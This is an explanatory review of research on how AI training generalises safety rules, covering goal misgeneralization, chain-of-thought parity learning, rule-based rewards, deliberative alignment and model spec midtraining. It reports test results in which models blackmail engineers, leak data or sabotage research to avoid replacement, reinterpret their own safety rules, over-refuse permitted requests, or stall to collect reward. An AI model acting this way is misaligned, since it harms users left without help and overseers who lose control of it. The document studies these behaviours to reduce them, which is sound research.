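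Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that work this way. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each of a set of multiple-choice science questions. Then they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the opposite. Each character states their name before answering, which shows which policy the model is using. After this fine-tuning, the model replied about half the time as Alice and half as Bob.

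Next, they used RL to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero. Refusing on B was part of the policy that earned the most reward on A. The model could still answer the questions labelled B, and no reward had encouraged it to refuse them. When they trained on label B instead, the model became Bob and refused on A.

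Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed an idealised mixture in which the policies stay fixed and training changes only their probabilities. They proved that any policy that earns less than the best one eventually disappears. If two policies tie for the best reward and one starts out more likely, its advantage grows as long as some other policy earns less. "Seek red" and "seek crosses" would tie in the opening example, so in such a mixture a small initial preference for one would grow even though the reward never favoured it.

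In another experiment, each question was labelled with a year. One policy answered questions labelled up to 2024, another up to 2025 and a third up to 2026, and each refused later ones. RL on questions from 2025 made the second policy dominant, and further RL on questions from 2026 made the third dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. This illustrates how a developer could keep correcting a model on recent tasks without improving its behaviour on future ones. However, none of the three policies answered questions from 2027, so selecting among them couldn't have produced one that did. Even training directly on 2027 questions might have been slow, because a model that almost always refuses produces few successful groups.

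Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately wrote the link between Alice and refusing on B into the training data, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training creates such links. The construction also worked with larger models of up to 27 billion weights, and when two different question sets replaced the labels. The effect was slightly weaker when the policies differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, rather than in their names. The researchers had difficulty making several of these changes at once.

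### What distinguishing cases can fix

One remedy is to train on cases where the intended goal and the alternatives lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The share of such cases needed varies. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, agents kept heading for the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough.

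They also proved that training may fail to teach the intended goal when the levels that distinguish it from the wrong one are rare. If 1% of levels distinguish the goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1% of the maximum reward, so training that stops within 1% of the maximum may settle on either goal.

Developers can give rare cases more weight by selecting levels according to regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent currently gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so training keeps returning to those levels. When 1% of levels distinguished the goals, every regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested solved the corner problem. The best method, which calculated regret exactly, succeeded in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished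 the goals.

Regret is harder to measure in practice. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one method that had to estimate regret did worse than ordinary training. Regret-based selection also needs a way to reach the cases that distinguish the possible rules, and correct rewards in those cases. If a reward model wrongly penalises answering in emergencies, selecting more emergencies would teach the wrong rule more thoroughly.

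When a target combines several features, training needs a near miss for each one, an object that lacks that feature but has all the others. Suppose the target is a red cross and the mazes also contain red rings, which earn no reward. An agent that heads for anything red now wastes steps, but one that heads for any cross still performs perfectly. To rule out that second strategy, the mazes also need unrewarded crosses of other colours. Developers can only design near misses for features they have thought of, and few people would think of separating the red and green channels of a yellow line.

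Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work at Aligned AI, tried to find the rival goals automatically. Their agent explored 50 new CoinRun levels without reward and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between them by looking at two images. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued both goals equally without the human choice. The evidence is limited because the method is proprietary and was tested on only one game, but it suggests that people may need to supply very little information once the candidate goals are known.

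### From mazes to language models

Maze agents are good evidence that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that, but they are much weaker evidence about which goal a language model would acquire. Brown and Young's agents started from random weights and were trained only on mazes. A language model is trained on a vast amount of text before its first reward, which largely determines which features it can easily use. A developer can also tell it in words what the goal is. An agent's preference for shape over colour in a maze therefore doesn't indicate whether a language model in an office would follow "personal records" over "unauthorised".

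The basic confusion does occur in language models, though. *Spurious Tool Use*, a paper from 2026, describes agents that learned through RL when to search the web and when to run Python code. In training, factual questions came with a particular pair of answer tags and usually required a search, while maths questions required code. When maths questions later had the same tags, the agents called the search tool even though they needed code. This is a choice of tool rather than a final goal, but the cause is the same, since the tags and the type of question both predicted the right action in training.

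The effects of training order are the least certain to carry over to language models, but they could matter most, because developers train these models in several stages. Suppose the office assistant first learns to decline when unauthorised people ask for salary data, and later when they ask for personal records. If it behaves like the maze agents, the second stage would mainly strengthen the shared feature, "unauthorised", and teach it little about personal records. It might then decline when an unauthorised person asks for the lunch menu. Brown and Young did not test language models, so this is only a prediction, but a developer could easily check it by including harmless requests from unauthorised people in the tests after each stage.

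## Does splitting a rule into parts make it easier to learn?

When an office assistant is trained only on final decisions, the feedback doesn't identify which part of a request it misjudged. Its developers could instead have it write down whether the request seeks personal records, whether the requester is unauthorised and whether there is an emergency. They could then correct each answer separately. Parity is a demanding test of this idea because it is hard to learn from final answers alone.

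### A parity in five steps

Suppose a network has to decide whether the number of 1s in 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 is odd. It can read the bits from left to right and keep a running result that is 1 if the count so far is odd and 0 if it is even.

| Step | Previous result | New bit | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last result is 1, so the count is odd. The first step copies a bit, and each of the others is the XOR of two values. This turns a parity with leap 5 into four problems with leap 2. If the five bits are hidden among 100, then under the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues, learning the whole parity would take about 100 million training steps and learning each XOR would take on the order of 100, ignoring constants.

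This works only if each result becomes an input to the next step. A network that had to calculate the third result from the original bits would again have to calculate a three-way parity. Language models meet this requirement when they write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one.

Splitting can help with the office rule in the same way. If "unauthorised" means that the requester and the file belong to different departments, the assistant can first write down whether the departments match, which leaves a plain conjunction with an exception.

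### Training on the partial results

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a small transformer can learn any parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the partial results. They arranged these results as a tree, in which each result combines two earlier ones. They also used teacher forcing, so during training the model receives the correct earlier results instead of its own.

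One update is enough because the right pair of inputs is easy to distinguish from the others. With values of +1 and −1, a partial result is the product of the two values it combines, so multiplying the partial result by those two values always gives 1. For almost any other pair, the same calculation gives 1 in about half the examples and −1 in the rest, so the average is close to 0. With d bits, slightly more than d² examples are enough to separate the two cases.

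The network's design made the task easier, though, because one of its layers already contained a fixed function that turns the average of two values into their product. Training only had to find which two positions to combine. Kim and Suzuki also proved that training on the final answer alone is hard, but their proof allows adversarial errors in the gradient, as do many of the other bounds on parity.

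The experiments used 64-bit inputs, in which up to 32 bits affected the answer. With 32 relevant bits, the tree has 31 partial results. A model trained only on the final answer learned nothing, and adding layers did not help. With teacher forcing, the model solved the problem.

Another model trained on all the partial results but had to work from its own earlier outputs. It got much better at the partial results but never improved on the final answer. Parity is very sensitive to errors because each wrong step flips the final answer. If each of 31 steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the final answer is right 77% of the time. At 90% per step, it is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Kim and Suzuki solved this by blanking out the later steps until the earlier ones were informative, and the model then learned the tree level by level.

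*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the theory to the parity of all the bits in the input. It derives a favourable bound on the error when the model writes intermediate steps and a much weaker one when it doesn't. The weaker bound fits the fragility that Hahn and Rofin found, though it doesn't prove that learning fails.

Intermediate labels make it much easier to teach a parity that someone already knows, but they don't help discover an unknown one. To write the correct partial results for a parity of five bits out of 100, a developer has to know which five bits it uses, and finding those bits is the hard part of the problem.

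### Can a reward for the final answer elicit the steps?

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewarding correct answers is enough to make a model write useful steps, which would make labeling the steps unnecessary. The task was to compute the parity of 50 bits. They trained transformers on a mixture of short examples, which gave the bits and their parity, and long examples, which also gave all the running results. They then rewarded the models for correct final answers.

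When a quarter of the examples were long, the models learned to write the steps a quarter of the time. They were always right when they wrote the steps and guessed when they didn't, so their accuracy was 62.5%. But when the models always chose the most probable next token, their accuracy was 50%, even after millions of examples.

Suppose the model has just written a token equal to the first bit. In 25% of cases this token starts a long answer, and in 37.5% it is a short answer that happens to match the first bit. Stopping is therefore more probable than continuing, so the model stops every time. If p is the share of long examples, the model continues only when p is greater than (1 − p)/2, which means when p exceeds one third. Tsilivis and colleagues found this threshold in both their proof and their experiments.

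Reward raises the share of long answers because they are right twice as often as short ones. If training keeps only the correct answers, 25 long ones remain for every 37.5 short ones, so the long share rises to 40%, which is past the threshold. Each further round doubles the ratio of long to short answers. In this idealised picture, six rounds would be enough to pass the threshold even if only 1% of examples had been long at the start. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% with a tiny fraction of the number of examples used in pre-training, and answers grew from 1 token to 50. RL sometimes failed when it began before the model had properly learned the long answers.

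The training data already contained the steps, so RL made an existing method more common. The result does not hold if the long examples are exponentially rare.

### Easy problems as a route to hard ones

A general-purpose model may have seen plenty of step-by-step reasoning, but none for the task it is being trained on. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding final answers can be enough to teach such a model to reason through the task step by step, provided that some of the training problems are easy.

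The theory uses a puzzle with two chains of linked points. Given a starting point, the model has to identify the end of the chain containing that point. The model can follow the links one at a time, and it starts with a slight bias toward moving forward. If it jumps to a random place, it is equally likely to reach the end of either chain.

In a simplified version, suppose each step avoids such a jump 80% of the time, and training raises this to 81%. The chance of a correct answer then rises by half a percentage point on a one-step problem, but by only about 0.0006 points on a 50-step problem, which is far too little for RL to detect. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that without easy problems, the training time needed before the model changes much grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With enough easy problems, the model learns to follow the links and can then solve longer chains.

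They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on systems of equations in which the value of one variable depends on others. They tested it on problems of complexity 15:

| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on problems of difficulty 10 or below worked far better than training on problems at the test difficulty. More training would not have closed the gap, because learning on the hard problems had levelled off. Easy problems still helped when the number of difficulty levels was the same, so variety alone was not the cause. A model trained only on very easy problems also failed, so the training range has to extend some way towards the test difficulty.

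Developers without easy problems can create them by showing the model part of the solution. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) built a task with 16 steps. At each step, the model chooses a bit, then has to write the parity of that bit, an input bit and the previous parity. A model that guesses gets all 16 parities right once in 65,536 attempts. The researchers started by showing the model nearly the whole solution and rewarding it for finishing the last step, where a guess succeeds half the time. They hid more of the solution as the model improved.

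Llama 3.2 1B learned the task this way in under 700 iterations. Labelled examples followed by ordinary RL taught it only the format. The intermediate labels were not enough, even though the 1,024 examples contained every partial result, because each step was still a three-way parity and there were too few examples to learn it. Practising one step at a time helped because the model tried both values of the bit it was free to choose and learned that the parity changed with it. On real mathematics problems, the method did not help models already tuned to follow instructions, probably because their training had already covered most of the problem types.

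### Can the order of training do harm?

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three orders of training on a rule with exceptions. Learners sorted eight drawings of bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions. This kind of rule is Type V in the classification by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins.

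All 207 participants saw each bug equally often over 240 trials. One group began with the six regular bugs and then saw more and more exceptions. Another began with many exceptions and saw fewer over time, and a third saw a constant mixture. Rubruck and colleagues also trained one small network on each participant's exact sequence. The table shows how many learners followed both the rule and its exceptions in the final test.

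| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, then more exceptions | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mixture | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Many exceptions first, then fewer | 19.4% | 29.2% |

So a bad order can do harm, at least for a while. The last group saw no exceptions in its final block, and many of those learners drifted back to the simple rule. To test whether the networks had permanently lost the exceptions, Rubruck and colleagues gave every network an additional final block with the normal mixture. This removed the harm completely and reduced the benefit of starting with the rule to 4 percentage points of accuracy on exceptions. The human participants had no such block, so their loss may also have been temporary.

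Starting with the rule helped more when networks had more to unlearn. It improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points after earlier training on a one-feature rule, compared with 1.8 points after training on XOR. Networks trained on one feature had almost stopped representing the other features, and gradually adding exceptions seems to help them recover those features.

The networks were tiny, had noise deliberately added, and trained on all eight possible cases, so the experiment didn't test new ones. A quarter of the trials were exceptions, far more than one in 5,000. Rubruck and colleagues note that if exceptions are rare enough, the small loss of accuracy on regular cases can cancel the gain. For the office assistant, it would be reasonable to start with ordinary refusals, introduce emergencies gradually, and finish with a mixture. The final mixture probably matters more than the gradual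 introduction, because the harm came from leaving the exceptions out at the end.

Brown and Young's maze agents kept their early preferences because nothing in the second stage contradicted them, whereas an exception contradicts the simple rule each time it appears.

### Imitating rules or using them

A model can also write a whole rule as its intermediate step. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva et al., 2026) studies questions about what a person in a story believes and will do. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. A suitable rule would be "if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte".

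The experiments used five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, and four sets of questions. GPT-5 mini wrote the example rules without seeing the correct answers. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training | What the model writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 45.5% |
| None | Rule, then answer | 52.4% |
| Labelled examples | Answer | 66.7% |
| Labelled examples | Rule, then answer | 61.4% |
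| RL | Free reasoning, then answer | 67.0% |
| RL | Rule, then answer | 74.2% |

Training the model to imitate rules lowered its score by 5.3 points compared with training it on answers alone. Most of the drop came from two of the four sets of questions. One likely cause is that the training loss covers every token, and a rule has many more tokens than an answer, so the model can reduce its loss mainly by copying the wording of the rules. With RL, the reward depended mostly on the answer, so writing a rule was useful only if it led to a correct answer.

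The comparison is incomplete because no model trained by RL wrote only answers. The 7.2-point gain is therefore over free reasoning, and the comparison with 66.7% also involves a different training method. Rules were also shorter than free reasoning, but limiting free reasoning to a similar length on one set of questions did not remove the gap.

The reward was 2 points for a correct answer and minus 2 for a wrong one, plus or minus half a point for the format, which required the word "if". Because it didn't depend on whether the rule was true, a model could earn full reward with an irrelevant rule. Oh and colleagues tested the rules indirectly by giving them to another model, GPT-4o-mini. Its answers got worse with rules from the two smallest models and mostly improved with rules from the larger ones. So at least some of the small models' rules were poor, even though writing them had usually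 made those models more accurate.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A rule can also be split into parts for the grader instead of the model in training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI divided a safety policy into propositions, which are simple statements about a response, such as "refuses" or "contains judgmental language". The grader, a language model, estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and a fitted formula combines these probabilities into a reward for RL.

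One of their rules covers requests that the model should refuse outright, such as some requests for criminal advice. In simplified form, it sorts responses into three classes:

- Ideal: refuses, is not judgmental and does not comply.
- Less good: refuses and does not comply, but is judgmental.
- Unacceptable: complies.

To score a class, the method multiplies the probabilities of its parts, then rescales so that the class scores add up to 1. Suppose the grader estimates that a brief, polite response has a 98% chance of being a refusal, a 2% chance of being judgmental and a 1% chance of complying. An ideal response refuses without judging or complying, so the product for "ideal" is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.951, or 0.97 after rescaling. The next table also uses invented numbers. Its total is the helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model, plus 2 times the ideal score, minus 3 times the unacceptable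 score.

| Response | Helpfulness | Ideal | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, polite refusal | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 2.11 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Instructions for the crime | 1.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.50 |

The instructions would have scored highest on helpfulness alone. Mu and colleagues generated responses whose correct ranking they knew, then fitted the weights to them. For each pair, the fitting procedure adds a penalty unless the better response scores at least 1 point more than the worse one. All the gaps in the table exceed 1, so these weights would incur no penalty. The real formula had 20 features for outright refusals, and fitting it took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

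In a human evaluation, the model trained this way scored an F1 of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety comparisons. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the percentage of responses without unsafe content and the percentage of acceptable requests that the model did not refuse.

| Model | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
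| Human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human comparisons was the safest of the three, but it refused too much, which gave it the lowest F1 score, below even the model with no safety training. A developer who considers an unsafe response much worse than a needless refusal could still reasonably prefer training on human comparisons.

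An earlier version of that model had refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. Only a third of the human comparisons for acceptable requests included a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model never properly learned that refusing could be wrong. Mu and colleagues corrected the data before comparing the two methods. Rule-based rewards avoid this gap because they score whatever the model does in training, including needless refusals. They also needed only 518 human-labeled responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

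### What the parts cost

The more propositions a grader has to judge, the more likely it is to get at least one wrong. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, averaged 93.6% accuracy on single propositions, and progressively smaller ones averaged 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%. If errors are independent, a grader with 93.6% accuracy judges all three propositions in a set correctly 82% of the time, and one with 74.8% accuracy does so 42% of the time. These figures are from 2024, and current models are probably much better graders, but a policy with many parts still needs very high accuracy on each.

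A weighted sum of propositions also cannot express a conjunction. Suppose a response should earn 1 point if it is both polite and a refusal, and 0 otherwise. A rude response that complies earns 0, so there is no constant to add. A polite response that complies and a rude refusal must also earn 0, so politeness and refusal each have a weight of 0. But then a polite refusal also earns 0. Weights of one half would give the polite refusal the highest score, but polite instructions for a crime would earn half the reward.

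Mu and colleagues avoid this by including the class scores, which are products. Their formula can therefore express conjunctions, but only those that someone wrote into the rules. The formula doesn't determine whether a request calls for refusal. A content policy assigns each request to a category, which determines the rule that applies. If an automated classifier puts an emergency in the wrong category, even accurate grading of the response will reinforce the wrong behaviour.

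Splitting the rule also helps the learner less here than it did in the parity experiments, where a label for each partial result showed the network which step was wrong. In rule-based rewards, the formula combines the parts into a single score before the model receives it, so a low score could mean that the response was rude or that it complied. Splitting the policy still helps the grader apply it and lets developers correct one part at a time.

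Later work, including *From Constitutions to Control*, has continued to score each behaviour separately. In that paper, the separate scores made an unintended reward for sycophancy easy to spot.

### Norms written in logic

Logic can express conditions and exceptions exactly. Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan use it to teach norms to RL agents, as AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains. They build on methods that write norms in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In this language, the personal-records rule is

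$$\text{always}\;\big((A \land B \land \lnot C) \rightarrow \text{decline}\big)$$

The symbols mean "if A and B hold and C does not, then decline". An if-then statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. In the earlier example, the condition holds for only 1.98% of requests, so an assistant rewarded each time the formula is true would be rewarded on the other 98.02% whatever it did. An agent that can prolong its task may learn to stall to collect these rewards. Neufeld and colleagues showed that in some situations no choice of reward works, because the agent either ignores the norm or stalls. They propose punishing violations instead, since a violation can occur only when the condition holds.

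This also lets them handle duties that arise after a violation. A driver who is less than 10 metres behind another car has already broken the rule on distance, and should now slow down to widen the gap. An office assistant that has wrongly disclosed a record might have a duty to report the disclosure. Each norm has its own penalty, so an agent that has broken one still has a reason to limit the damage.

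When norms conflict, developers rank them, and an algorithm calculates penalties large enough to enforce the ranking. In a test on a grid, an agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market before a deadline, and the deadline ranked higher. The agent crossed a dangerous area once because there was no other way to reach the market. It did not cross again, even though doing so would have brought in more resources.

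This guarantee holds only if the agent learns the best possible behaviour for its rewards and penalties, though rule-based rewards offer no comparable guarantee. It also depends on knowing when a norm applies. On a grid, a program can check exactly whether the agent has entered a dangerous area. For the office assistant, a grader would have to decide from a message whether there is an emergency, and each time it missed one, the assistant would be penalised for correctly answering.

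## Do models apply safety rules more widely when taught the reasons for them?

Developers cannot write a rule for every request an office assistant will receive. Suppose an assistant has been taught not to disclose personal records, and an unauthorised person asks which colleague took the most sick leave last year. The assistant might answer because it does not treat a ranking as a personal record. Its developers could add a rule about sick leave, then another for the next gap they notice. Or they could teach it the reason for the original rule, which is that employees gave the company this information for limited purposes and disclosing it could harm them. An assistant that can use this reason would decline to name the colleague but could still give the company-wide average, even if nobody had foreseen either request.

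The main argument for explicit rules is that people can check whether a model follows them. An auditor can count how often the assistant declined when conditions A and B held and C did not, but would find it much harder to judge whether it gave privacy enough weight. A model taught the reason for a rule can also argue that the reason doesn't apply. If the colleague has already told half the office about an operation, for example, the assistant might conclude that telling one more person does no harm.

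### How OpenAI and Anthropic combine the two

OpenAI defends explicit rules in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If a model is told only to be helpful and safe, the public has no specific boundary to debate, and the model decides every case itself. Published rules let people tell whether an odd reply is a mistake or intended. They also make behaviour more predictable when the model doesn't know a user's full situation, which it rarely does. OpenAI thinks more intelligent models will still need rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

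The rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still leave a good deal of room for judgement. They include root-level rules and defaults that users or developers can override. For unclear cases, OpenAI lists considerations for the model to weigh, such as whether an action can be undone, and it wants the model to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. But OpenAI limits what the model may do with these reasons. It does not want the model to pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity independently of its instructions.

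Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgement. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis behind this approach, that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do where no rule applies. The rival hypothesis is that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, so more detailed rules would work better. Claude's constitution also has firm rules, such as a ban on helping anyone build biological weapons, and much of it is specific enough to test. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 211 behaviours that other researchers had extracted from it. Since both companies use rules and reasons, the practical question is how much each type of guidance adds.

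### Deliberative alignment

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024. It trains a model to reason over the written rules before it answers. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a version that works like this:

1. Write requests to which one of the rules applies.
2. Give a model each request together with the full text of the rules, and ask it to consider them as it reasons.
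3. Keep only the attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer follow the rules.
4. Remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers that remain.

In the last step, the model has to produce the same reasoning without seeing the rules, so it must store them in its weights. The office assistant might learn to write that the file belongs to another department, that nobody is in danger and that it should therefore decline. This reasoning gives the model more information than the label "decline" would, much as partial results do when a model learns parity.

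Deliberative alignment teaches a model to apply rules, and the model learns the reasons for those rules only if the text or the example reasoning includes the reasons. OpenAI says the method helps but is "not a complete solution", because a model can still produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

### Documents before demonstrations

Li and colleagues tried to fix this problem by teaching a model the intended reasons before fine-tuning it on ordinary example conversations. Their method, model spec midtraining, adds a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification.

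Li and colleagues first tested this idea on cheese preferences. In the example conversations, the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The examples didn't establish whether these preferences came from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability and another on documents that attributed them to support for America. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

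The first model came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had read the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the conversations contributed too.

This is good evidence that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but weaker evidence that the model understood a reason. Hahm and colleagues' documents linked a rubber-duck style to hostility towards friendship, and fine-tuning on the style brought out the hostility, although neither explains the other. The cheese documents may have worked the same way, by linking certain cheeses to a wider value. Researchers could test this by writing documents in which the assistant likes both cream cheese and cheap furniture, without connecting the two.

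### From conversations to agents

The second experiment tested for agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. The model handled a company's email, and the messages indicated that it might be replaced. It could try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The training conversations contained no such scenarios. They were single exchanges without tools, and their requests did not leave the model to find an incentive to misbehave on its own.

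The documents discussed a specification about self-preservation. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions, averaged over the tests. The baseline uses the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment.

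| Model | Before training | Deliberative alignment baseline | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on both the documents and the conversations worked far better than training on either alone. The documents also helped when the example conversations contained no reasoning, and models trained that way still did better than the baseline. This could be useful to developers who prefer not to train a model's reasoning directly because they want to read it for signs of trouble.

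How much the documents added depends heavily on the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the combined method's misalignment rate was about a tenth of the baseline's, but for Qwen3-32B it was half. The amount of fine-tuning also matters. Li and colleagues varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many conversations with reasoning to do equally well, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. With enough conversations, the baseline caught up and both methods brought misalignment close to zero, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

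The email test had an unfamiliar format, but it measured self-preservation, which the specification had been written about. The result shows that models can apply a principle from conversations when they act as agents. That is valuable, but it doesn't show that they can handle a kind of problem the specification never mentioned.

The agent and cheese experiments also differed in the order of training. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one author explained that the agent experiments started from models that already followed instructions, to see whether the method would work on production models. In the cheese experiment, the documents came before any chat training. None of these experiments compared the two orders directly.

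### Bare rules, subrules and reasons

In the most direct test of rules against reasons, Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second expanded each rule into many subrules, and the third explained the values behind each rule. The second and third were equally long, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

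Both additions reduced misalignment in the agent tests. Li and colleagues also checked the models' reasoning for what they call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For example, an office assistant might decide that a rule protecting employees' records no longer applies to someone who resigned yesterday.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and subrules | Rules and reasons |
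|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Teaching the reasons worked best, but teaching subrules achieved 44% of the same reduction in one model and 67% in the other. This makes sense because a subrule that covers former employees would block the excuse about the resignation, but not the next excuse, that the person asking used to be the employee's manager. The reason for the rule counts against both.

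The comparison between subrules and reasons is fairly well controlled, since both specifications had the same length. Comparing either with bare rules is less well controlled, because there was less to write about the shortest specification in the same number of tokens, so the documents about it may have been more repetitive. Some of the benefit of adding subrules or reasons may therefore come from more varied documents.

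The experiment supports writing down the reasons for rules, which Anthropic and OpenAI both already do to some extent. It doesn't favour Claude's constitution over OpenAI's Model Spec, because all three specifications contained explicit rules. The experiment didn't test reasons without rules, or a specification with both subrules and reasons, which a developer might reasonably expect to work best.

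### Teaching Claude Why

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools.

They tested remedies by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 and evaluating it on honeypots, scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. These covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always refused to misbehave, but misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%.

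For the next version, they added instructions to the prompt when generating the answers, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training, as in deliberative alignment. The assistant resisted in both datasets, but it discussed its ethical obligations more in the new one. In one answer generated without the instructions, the assistant analyzed its goals at length, then rejected sabotage in a sentence or two. In an answer generated with them, it explained that changing performance data would be falsification, then planned to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

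| Training data | Approximate size | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, ordinary answers | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, answers with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because its dataset reduced misalignment as much as one 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. In the smaller dataset's conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one published example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act more widely without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests faster ways to get their approval.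 It doesn't use tools or face any threat to itself.

Training on the advice also seems to have helped more broadly. The model trained on it scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, ahead of the models trained on either set of honeypots. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiment with Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

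Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training a model to advise users changes how it acts as an agent because the advice teaches ethical reasoning, which the model can then apply to its own actions. But training on bad medical advice made other models harmful on unrelated subjects, presumably without teaching them reasons for being harmful. Good advice may similarly strengthen a general tendency to be conscientious. Both explanations predict fewer harmful actions in honeypots. Their predictions differ in cases like the office emergency, where a model that is only cautious would probably decline to answer, while one that understands the rule's purpose would probably answer.

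### Documents and stories about Claude

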